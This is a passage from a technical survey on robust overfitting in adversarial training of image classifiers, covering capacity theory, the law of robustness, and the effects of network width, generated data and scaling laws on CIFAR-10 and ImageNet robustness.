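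The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255, then for five more with a larger limit. The training loss fell much further than it did from random initialization, but they left out data augmentation in the last five epochs, which makes the training images easier to fit.

The network that moved to 16/255 had 32% robust accuracy at that budget. The new start may not have helped much, since ten-step PGD training reached 30.65% at the same budget in the work on fast adversarial training mentioned earlier. The network that moved to 32/255 had only 16% robust accuracy at that budget, compared with 10% for guessing, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 33%.

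A low training loss can also be misleading if the attack used in training is weak. At a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet a network that Shaeiri's team trained at 0.5 reached 80% accuracy against the attack used in training. An attack with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations reduced its accuracy to 30%, and another variant reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to resist a weak attack, so any claim that a network fits its adversarial training data should be checked with a stronger attack on the same training images.

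### What a shortage of capacity can still mean

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet has enough parameters to fit adversarial versions of all the training images, even with random labels. For networks of that size, "insufficient capacity" can only refer to effective capacity under the usual training setup of limited epochs, weight decay and augmentation. The observation of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues holds in that sense, but it does not show that smoothing has used up the network's parameters.

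It is unclear whether smaller networks can fit adversarial training data. Chen Liu's 2020 paper notes that small networks often have robust solutions that training at a constant adversarial budget fails to find, since pruning large networks can produce small robust ones. But a network can be robust on many images without fitting all of them.

To test whether robust training error comes from optimisation or a shortage of parameters, an experiment could hold a ResNet-18 and its data fixed and change only the training procedure. Some runs would train for several hundred epochs instead of 100. Others would phase in the adversarial loss, as Dong's team did, or raise the perturbation budget gradually. If the robust training error fell towards zero, the earlier error came from optimisation. If every run stalled at about the same error, and only a wider network lowered it, a shortage of parameters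 would be the better explanation.

Even then, all the training methods might fail to find the same solution. A stricter test would first fit a large network to the adversarial data, then prune it to the size of a ResNet-18 and continue adversarial training. If the pruned network kept a low robust training error under a strong attack, that would show that a network of its size can fit the data. A high error would be inconclusive, because pruning can also fail to find a solution that exists.

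## How many parameters robustness requires in theory

Proofs can separate the effect of a network's size from the success of its training, because they concern which functions a network of that size can compute, however its weights are found. A network can resist attacks on every training image with roughly as many parameters as there are pixel values in the whole training set. But to resist attacks on new images, it may in the worst case need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the number of pixel values per image.

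### Why memorising neighbourhoods is cheap

Memorising training data without adversarial perturbations takes very few parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network can memorise N separated points with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 images, √N is about 224. However, each weight must then be stored at very high precision.

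Fitting a whole neighbourhood around each point takes more parameters. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that about N·d nonzero weights are enough, again up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input values. Their proof requires the perturbation budget to be less than a quarter of the distance between the closest points of different classes. CIFAR-10 meets this condition, since that distance is 0.212, a quarter of it is 0.053, and the usual budget is 0.031.

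A simple construction for ℓ∞ budgets shows where the number N·d comes from. For each training image xᵢ, the network does the following:

1. It computes the absolute difference between each input value and the matching value of xᵢ. This takes two ReLU units per value, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).
2. It finds the largest of these differences by comparing them in pairs, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The result t is the ℓ∞ distance from the input to xᵢ.
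3. It turns t into a "bump" that equals 1 up to a radius r and 0 beyond a larger radius R:

$$\mathrm{bump}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(R-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(r-t)}{R-r}$$

The score for each class is the sum of the bumps of its training images. For CIFAR-10, r can be 8/255 and R can be 0.106, which is half the smallest distance between classes. An image's own bump equals 1 everywhere in the box around it. Images of other classes are at least 0.181 away from any point in the box, so their bumps are 0 there and the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

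Each image takes a fixed multiple of 3,072 weights, mostly to store its pixel values. The radius r appears only as a number in the formula, so a radius of 8/255 takes as many weights as one of 1/255.

Real networks need even fewer than N·d parameters. For CIFAR-10, N·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, but in Yinpeng Dong's experiments a Wide ResNet with about 36.5 million parameters fitted randomly labelled images under attack.

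### Bounds that depend on the size of the perturbation

Kim and colleagues expressed the number of parameters as a function of ρ, the ratio between the perturbation radius and half the distance between classes. These parameter counts are sufficient under an ℓ2 budget, up to logarithmic factors. The last column gives the range of ρ for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

| Ratio ρ | Sufficient parameters | Range at CIFAR-10's size |
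|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | Up to 0.00000007 |
| Up to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) | Up to 0.0036 |
| Above that | N·d²·ρ⁴ | Above 0.0036 |

In the middle range, the network may still fail on an arbitrarily small part of each ball.

Robust fitting therefore needs more parameters than ordinary fitting unless the budget is far too small to matter in practice. At ρ = 0.3, the last formula gives 3.8 billion parameters, about 25 times N·d. Much of the difference arises because Kim's team counted every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros, whereas Li, Jin and colleagues counted only nonzero weights.

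The number of parameters needed rises with ρ because of the first layer. A network can save parameters by projecting the input onto m directions. A random projection scales the distances between points by about √(m/d), but the balls around them keep their radius, so they stay apart only if they are small enough. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) uses this idea to show that the width need only grow logarithmically with N. According to Kim and colleagues, this holds for ρ up to 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

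For larger ratios, Kim's team proved that some networks need a wide first layer. Their example puts one class at the origin and the other at d points, each with a single input value of 1 and the rest 0. The output of a first layer with m units does not change along at least d − m directions. If a line from the origin in one of these directions passes too close to one of the d points, the ball around that point contains an input for which the network gives the same output as for one near the origin. Avoiding this takes at least ρ²d units. At ρ = 0.3 and d = 3,072, the minimum is about 276 units, or 850,000 weights in a fully connected first layer.

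For this worst case, the proven minimum is therefore under a million parameters, and the number proven sufficient is in the hundreds of millions. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million, between the two, so theory does not settle whether it can fit every CIFAR-10 image robustly. A construction also does not show that training would find the solution. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) notes the same limitation for its own networks, which memorise N points when there is no attack.

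### Accurate on new images but robust only on old ones

Cheap memorisation suggests an explanation for one of the odder features of robust overfitting, which is that accuracy on unaltered test images holds up while robust accuracy falls. Li and Li (2023), in *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, started from an ordinary classifier f_clean that is accurate but easy to attack, and added a correction around each training image:

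$$f(x)=f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

The bracket 1[·] equals 1 inside the ball around training image i and 0 elsewhere. Inside a ball, the two copies of f_clean cancel and leave the correct label yᵢ. Outside the balls, the network is the ordinary classifier. The network therefore has nearly perfect robust accuracy on the training images and high accuracy on new unaltered images, but an attacker can easily fool it on new images because they almost always lie outside the balls.

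If the ordinary classifier has moderate size, the corrections add only about N·d parameters. Li and Li also proved that a two-layer convolutional network reaches this state after adversarial training on artificial images in which one patch carries the label.

Real networks do more than this construction. At the end of adversarial training, the Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues still classified almost half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD attack, while an ordinary classifier gets almost none right. The network must therefore have learned something robust that applies beyond its training images, in addition to whatever it memorised.

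### When robustness on new images takes exponentially many parameters

Li, Jin and colleagues proved that robustness on new data can require a much larger network. Even when a flat boundary separates the classes and they lie well apart, there are data sets on which every ReLU network below a certain size has a robust test error above a fixed constant, and that size grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

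Their proof resembles Nakkiran's and uses a grid. Each of the first d − 1 input values takes one of K levels, which gives K^(d−1) grid points. Every point gets a label of +1 or −1. The last input value is slightly above one half for +1 and slightly below it for −1, so a linear classifier that reads this value classifies every unperturbed point correctly. An attacker can erase this difference, so a robust network has to determine each grid point's label from the first d − 1 values.

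If a network of moderate size could do this for every possible labelling, a somewhat larger one could produce all the labellings by changing its weights. Its VC dimension would be proportional to K^(d−1). But the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the network must be exponentially large in d. With d = 3,072 and classes as far apart as CIFAR-10's, the grid has about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ points and the lower bound is around 10³⁴⁵ parameters.

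A network of any size would fail on these data for a simpler reason. If the labels on the grid are random, 50,000 training images give the labels of at most 50,000 points and no information about the rest, so more parameters would not help.

The same team found that without the assumption of a flat boundary, even ordinary accuracy can require exponentially many parameters. Networks with about ten million parameters nevertheless classify photographs well, so photographs must have structure that the worst case lacks. Li and Li later proved the exponential bound for robustness under the more realistic assumption that an accurate ordinary classifier of moderate size exists, but their proof still relies on a worst-case distribution.

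One kind of structure may be that images lie near a surface with only k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. Li, Jin and colleagues proved that the number of parameters sufficient for robustness is then exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and that an exponential number can also be necessary. Their attacker may only move along the surface, unlike PGD, which can leave it. The lower bound also has little force for realistic numbers. Ignoring constants, it is

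$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

where s is the distance between the classes. For s = 0.212 and d = 3,072, this is below 1 unless k exceeds 138, so for smaller k it does not rule out any network.

### The law of robustness

A different line of work measures robustness by smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network can only be smooth and fit noisy training data closely if it has far more parameters than training examples. Let n be the number of examples, p the number of parameters and σ² the noise level, meaning the part of the labels' variance that no function of the input can predict. If the average squared training error is at most σ² − Δ, then with high probability

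$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}}$$

The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is measured in ℓ2 distance, and ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. When p is close to n, Lip(f) must be at least about √d. Keeping Lip(f) bounded requires p to be of order n·d. Liu and colleagues built their bound for hard images on this result.

The theorem also assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property.

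The proof starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels, each +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, either the share of inputs where the function equals +1 or the share where it equals −1 is at most about exp(−d/L²). If about half of the n labels are of each kind, the chance that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

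Bubeck and Sellke used a sum of bumps like the one above to show that the law is nearly tight. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

### The law applied to CIFAR-10

The table compares CIFAR-10's n·d of 154 million with the parameter counts of four networks from the robust overfitting experiments. The last column gives the largest d for which each network would have at least n·d parameters.

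| Network | Parameters (millions) | √(nd/p) at d = 3,072 | Largest d with p ≥ nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 220 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 2.1 | 730 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 | 1.8 | 920 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 0.8 | 5,300 |

At face value, ResNet-18 has about a fourteenth of the parameters it needs and WRN-28-10 about a quarter. Only WRN-70-16 has enough.

But d should probably be much smaller than the number of pixel values, because neighbouring pixels are closely related and photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would hold with an "effective dimension" in place of d, and cited estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, n·d would be 2 million, and even ResNet-18 would have more than five times as many parameters as the law requires.

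The same uncertainty affects their suggestion that robust ImageNet networks might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, at a time when the largest adversarially trained ones had 10⁸ to 10⁹. That range assumes an effective dimension of about a thousand or more. With the estimate of 40, their 14 million images would require about 560 million parameters, which the largest such networks already had. They called the comparison highly speculative, and warned that data confined to a small region behave as if their dimension were larger.

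Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, writes out the constants hidden in the formula, and the factor in front of the square root is at most 1/512 for data such as Gaussians. For ResNet-18, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.008, which any real classifier would easily exceed. The law is more useful for showing how the bound scales with model size, since it implies that halving the smallest possible Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters.

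Peter's main result replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme inputs. The law still holds unchanged if a measure of the network's complexity is at most 61n, which is about 3 million for CIFAR-10. This measure is at least several times p, so all four networks exceed the limit and a weaker bound applies to them. Peter also cites an analysis showing that random-feature models, whose first layer stays random, are not robust at any size, so having n·d parameters is not enough to guarantee robustness.

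### From smoothness to errors under attack

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers because it changes whenever the logits are rescaled. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore measured the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They considered a classifier that fits its training data better than any classifier in its family can fit the whole distribution. They proved that when d is large, this classifier's average distance is at most about √(p/(nd)), up to constants. This again means that keeping the distance large takes about n·d parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances and higher test accuracy.

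None of these results directly concerns robust test error. *Does Order Matter* tries to close the gap. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and average squared training error R, an attack with budget ε can raise that error to at most (√R + Lε)². On new data, the error cannot fall below the noise level σ², with or without an attack. The robust generalisation gap is therefore at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

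Suppose σ² is 0.04 and R is 0.01. Without an attack, the gap is at least 0.03. The guaranteed gap falls to 0.0175 when Lε is 0.05 and to zero when Lε is 0.1. Robust overfitting, in contrast, grows with the perturbation budget up to about 10/255. The inequality accounts for the harm from fitting noise, which exists without any attack, but not for the extra harm from adversarial training.

The paper then gives a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtained for ordinary training on arbitrary data. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is barely larger than it would be for a single training image. For functions with a small error, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius.

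### When overfitting is harmless

Overfitting is called benign when a model fits its training data perfectly without performing worse on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had proved this can occur in adversarial training of linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Another study found the opposite for linear regression and for very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. When the noise was substantial, those models fitted it and became steeper and easier to attack.

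Zhang, Ding and colleagues studied a simplified vision transformer. Each image consists of several patches. One patch holds a signal vector μ that depends on the class, and the others hold random noise. Two conditions make overfitting harmless:

- **Enough signal.** The number of training images times the squared signal-to-noise ratio has to exceed a constant.
- **A moderate attack.** The perturbation radius τ, which applies to each patch, has to stay below the signal's length ‖μ‖, up to a constant factor.

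The network then reaches almost zero robust training loss, and its robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, d is here the dimension of a patch and C is a constant. If the bound without an attack is e⁻¹², or 0.0006%, it rises to e⁻³, or 5%, when τ is half the signal's length, and to 62% when τ is 80% of it. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

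When the attack's perturbations are small, the transformer learns to attend to the patch with the signal. When they are moderate, its attention stays spread evenly over all patches, and it behaves like a linear model, which needs more signal and longer training.

In experiments on synthetic data with at most 22 training examples, the boundary between success and failure followed the predicted combination of sample size and signal-to-noise ratio. The tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet added artificial noise to the images.

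The model gives every image in a class a signal of the same strength, so no image is harder to recognise than another. Images in CIFAR-10 vary in difficulty, which seems to matter a good deal. The budget may exceed the signal in some images and not in others, and a network can then fit the weak images only by memorising their noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* explains robust overfitting in this way.

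### Consequences for the capacity argument

The constructions above are evidence against the volume argument of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. The parameters are needed to store each training image and tell it apart from images of other classes.

The theory gives more support to a different claim, that a network may need more parameters to be robust on new images than to be accurate on them, but this support is firm only in the worst case. The exponential bounds rely on data whose labels have no pattern that carries over to new points. Under the law of robustness, CIFAR-10 requires either 154 million or 2 million parameters, depending on the effective dimension, which is only roughly known.

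A lack of parameters also cannot account for the late decline in robustness. The best and final checkpoints of a training run have the same architecture and number of parameters, so the final network is large enough to compute the more robust function that the best checkpoint computed. The law of robustness is compatible with this decline because it restricts only networks whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that stopping training before the error falls that low avoids the need for a larger network, and cited the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as evidence.

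## Whether larger networks and more data remove the problem

Larger networks should reduce robust overfitting if it comes from limited capacity, and more images should reduce it if it comes from limited data. Larger networks are more robust but still lose robustness late in training, whereas enough extra images almost remove the decline.

### Wider networks

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied only the width factor, which multiplies the number of channels in each layer. At a width factor of 10, robust test error rose from 43.2% at the best checkpoint to 51.4% at the end of training. At 20, the largest their hardware could run, it rose from 41.8% to 48.8%. Doubling the width factor, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, therefore narrowed the gap only from 8.2 points to 7.0, and a large gap remained at every width they tried.

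Their width experiment also produced double descent, with test error falling, rising and falling again as the network grew rather than as training went on. In ordinary training, the rise usually comes near the size at which a network can just fit its training set, and larger networks keep improving. Researchers often use this to explain why overfitting does so little harm in deep learning. Under adversarial training, the final robust test error followed the same curve, but the second fall started at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images.

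Double descent does not explain robust overfitting, because it describes how test error differs between networks of different sizes at the end of training, while robust overfitting is a decline in one network's robust test performance late in training. This decline occurred in networks on both sides of the double descent peak in test error.

Robust overfitting may still be part of double descent over time. The robust test error of Chengyu Dong's large network fell again in very long runs, so a 200-epoch run may end before the error starts to fall again. Double descent would describe the rise in error without explaining it.

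### Retuning the smoothing penalty

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that the benefit of width depends on a setting that researchers often leave unchanged. A network is robust on an image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and no permitted change alters its answer. They use the term perturbation stability for the share of images on which no permitted change alters the answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

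They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, varying the width and the weight of the smoothing penalty (1/λ in the TRADES formula). The table gives some of the results in percent, with stability and robust accuracy measured under twenty-step PGD.

| Width factor | Penalty weight | Accuracy, unaltered images | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
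| 1 | 18 | 70.13 | 74.63 | 47.02 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 5 | 18 | 79.97 | 73.77 | 55.43 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

With the TRADES regularization weight set to 6, as in the original TRADES experiments, doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 brought no gain. The best weight was 9 for the narrowest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. Researchers who tuned the weight on a small network and reused it on a large one therefore underestimated the benefit of width.

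At the same penalty weight, wider networks were less stable, the opposite of what one would expect if smoothing used up scarce capacity. However, wider networks lost less accuracy when the penalty grew. Tripling its weight raised stability by about five points at every width, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6.1 points in the narrowest network and only 2.7 in the widest. Extra capacity seems to help a network be both smooth and accurate.

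Wu, Chen and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the lower stability. They proved that, for very wide networks close to their initial weights, the slope of the loss with respect to the image is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This upper limit does not prove that the slope grows with width, but the slopes they measured during training did grow with width.

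Searching for the best weight for the smoothing penalty takes a lot of computation on a wide network. One method tunes a thin network first, records the ratio between the ordinary loss and the penalty at the end of training, and then adjusts the weight on the wide network to keep the same ratio. For a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and a width factor of 10, this took 50 GPU hours instead of 192 and reached the same robustness. Under AutoAttack, the retuned network scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network.

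### Extra unlabelled images

In Rice's experiments, adding 500,000 unlabelled images lowered the best robust error of an 18-layer network from 46.7% to 40.2%. The added images came from Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and made up half of each batch.

The final error averaged 47.1%, almost seven points above the best error. Rice and colleagues attributed most of this gap to noise, because the error varied between epochs over a range of almost ten points and the smoothed curve was roughly flat. The noise also makes the best error look too low, since the lowest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance.

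### Generated images

Researchers can also produce extra images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al. both did this in 2021, and Rebuffi et al. prevented robust overfitting with a million generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang et al. (2023) did the same with a newer diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

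They trained WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so training took no longer than before. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in percent. The second column is calculated from these numbers. Training uses about 14 million generated images over 400 epochs, so images from a smaller set are repeated more often.

| Generated images | Average views of each | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Drop |
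|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

The decline disappeared between 200,000 and 500,000 generated images, and the best checkpoint moved from epoch 91 to the last few epochs. A million images also raised the peak by nine points, several times the gain from the extra parameters in the width experiment.

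The generator learned only from the 50,000 original photographs, so its images contain no information about the classes beyond what was already in the training set. They probably help by spreading the training over many more images, so that the network gains less from memorising any one of them. But adding images at a fixed training length also means that each image is repeated fewer times, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

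The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Researchers usually measure quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. With a million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.78% when the FID was 35.5 and 63.35% when it was 1.8.

### Whether extra data makes size more important

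Wang, Pang and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the training images fell as they added generated ones, while accuracy on test images rose. Adding more than 500,000 images brought only small gains. They concluded that the network lacked the capacity to use all the data, so they used WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, for their best results.

Their own runs suggest that training time limited accuracy more than network size did. A 400-epoch run uses only about 14 million generated images, so it cannot benefit much from a set of 20 or 50 million. When they trained the same WRN-28-10 on 20 million images and increased the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.69% to 67.31%, still without a late decline. Lower training accuracy also doesn't have to mean that the network is too small, since a network that sees each image fewer times memorises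 less.

They also inferred from the lower training accuracy that some generated images are hard to classify robustly. But to build the million-image set, they generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also cites work showing that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Generated images may therefore help partly because they are easy, which would fit Liu's finding that training on the easiest CIFAR-10 images does not produce robust overfitting.

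The larger network scored 2.2 points higher than WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack with a million generated images and 3.5 points higher with 50 million, though the runs in the second comparison differed in length and batch size. Rebuffi's team gained 3.5 points from the same change of network with one million images, and Gowal's team gained 2.7 with 100 million. Across the groups, the benefit of a larger network therefore does not clearly grow with the amount of data.

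If anything, Rice's results suggest the opposite. A Wide ResNet had about 3.5 percentage points less robust error than an 18-layer ResNet when neither used extra images, but only 1.7 points less when both used the extra unlabelled images, although the Wide ResNet figure in the second comparison comes from Carmon's team.

### Scaling laws for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. The network saw almost every image only once. For images of perfect quality, one of their formulas is

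$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on test images. A second fit converts this loss into accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack, with each 0.01 change in loss corresponding to roughly 0.75 points of accuracy.

The first term is 0.102 for WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million parameters, and 0.064 for WRN-70-16, which has 267 million. The difference corresponds to about 2.9 points of accuracy, close to the gains that the other groups measured. Increasing the data from 10 million to 100 million images lowers the second term from 0.243 to 0.143, which adds about 7.5 points. Using ten times as many parameters, starting from WRN-28-10, takes the same amount of extra computation but would add only about 3.3 points, so at this scale data limited accuracy more than parameters did.

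Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation as the best earlier network, the WRN-70-16 from Wang and Pang's team. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16, which is more than three times its size. They concluded that the earlier network was too large for its computing budget.

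The formula adds a term for network size to a term for data, which assumes that the effect of each does not depend on the other. It therefore cannot show whether size matters more when there are more data. The fit excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted the larger data sets. The smallest network, with 6 million parameters, did worse than the formula predicted when trained on the most data. Including the excluded runs barely changed the constants, but the underfitting is direct evidence that a small network can run short of capacity.

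Their design cannot test whether size prevents the late decline in robustness, since a network that sees each image once has little chance to memorise it. Poor images still caused a kind of overfitting, in that additional images stopped helping sooner on low-quality data sets.

### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

With unlimited parameters and perfect data, the loss in the formula falls to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. To find out why some error remains, Bartoldson's team examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the altered picture no longer clearly showed the labelled class. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer.

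If people classify the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the limit in the formula. Excluding the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

This affects whether a perfect robust fit is possible. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are far enough apart that no two conflict at a budget of 8/255, but an attacker can also reach images that are in no data set and that people would assign to another class. This gives some support to Balaji's argument that the neighbourhood of a bird photograph may contain deer. The explanation of robust overfitting by noisy labels also has some support, because a preliminary test found that attacks during training can produce invalid images too.

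The panel was very small, and its human members belonged to the research team. The attacks also targeted an unusually robust network, and earlier research had found that such attacks fool people more easily. Attacks on an ordinary adversarially trained network may produce fewer invalid images.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table lists some of the strongest published results under AutoAttack. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The parameter counts for the last three networks are approximate.

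| Source | Data set | Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 366 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Huang, Chen and Lin | CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 86 | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| Huang, Chen and Lin | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 76.30 | 56.42 |
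| Huang, Chen and Lin | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 76.86 | 55.53 |

Bartoldson's best network trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct. The 2026 vision transformer, ViT-B/2, comes within 1.7 points of it with less than a quarter of the parameters. Huang, Chen and Lin trained the transformer on 50 million generated images with an extra loss term, which pulls the classifier's representation of each attacked image towards the representation inside a diffusion model. The term added only 0.7 points. Without it, the same transformer scored 66.41% after 500 epochs on 20 million images and 71.31% after 2,000 epochs on 50 million, so more data and longer training added 4.9 points with no change in size.

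Both ImageNet networks started from DINOv3, a model that had learned general visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled web images, before adversarial training. Training with four million generated images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.40% to 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B and from 51.62% to 54.88% for the transformer. Larger networks also tend to do better on ImageNet, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

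### Distillation into small networks

Many devices cannot run a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. Adversarial distillation trains a small student network to match the output probabilities of a large, robust teacher network on attacked images. This often fails, and a more robust teacher can make the student worse.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* traces these failures to the images that a network of a given size consistently misclassifies under attack. MobileNet-V2 had 8,979 of them, while the larger ResNet-18 had 5,217. Lee and Chung took the lower count in the larger network as evidence of limited capacity. But they tested each network at its most robust epoch, so the counts include some images that the network had not learned by then but could still memorise with longer training.

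Their mathematical model shows how the teacher matters. With two classes, the student's loss on an image is

$$p\,\log(1+e^{-z})+(1-p)\,\log(1+e^{z})$$

where z is the student's score for the true class on the attacked image and p is the probability that the teacher gives that class. Suppose the student cannot represent the feature that identifies the image, so its score is 0. If the teacher is undecided, with p = 0.5, the loss is already at its minimum and the student has nothing more to learn from the image. If the teacher is 99% confident, the slope of the loss is −0.49, and the student can lower the loss only by memorising noise in that image.

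Experiments on real images supported this. Distillation reduced robust overfitting when the teacher was an earlier copy of the same network, taken from its most robust epoch, but worsened it when the teacher was the overfitted copy from the end of training. The teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. In this account, a network's size determines which images are too hard for it, and training it to fit those images anyway causes the overfitting.

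### What each explanation predicts

The capacity explanation correctly predicts that larger networks are more robust and that small ones underfit very large data sets, but its prediction for extra data is wrong. Every added image gives the network another neighbourhood to smooth, so a network short of capacity should do worse on test images. With extra data, however, WRN-28-10's robust test accuracy peaked about ten points higher and no longer declined after the peak.

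If the harm comes from memorising hard or doubtfully labelled images, width alone should not remove it, because a larger network can memorise the same images more completely. Extra data should help, because the network sees each image less often. Both predictions hold. Kanai and colleagues also report that their loss for images with small margins still improves robustness when training includes a million generated images, so treating hard images differently remains useful with more data.

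The learning rate also fell in the runs with generated images, but robustness did not decline. This qualifies the explanation based on a contest between trainer and attacker, because it means a falling learning rate does harm only if the network has images it can memorise. The explanation based on smoothness fits the width results best, because wider networks were less stable until the smoothing penalty increased with width.

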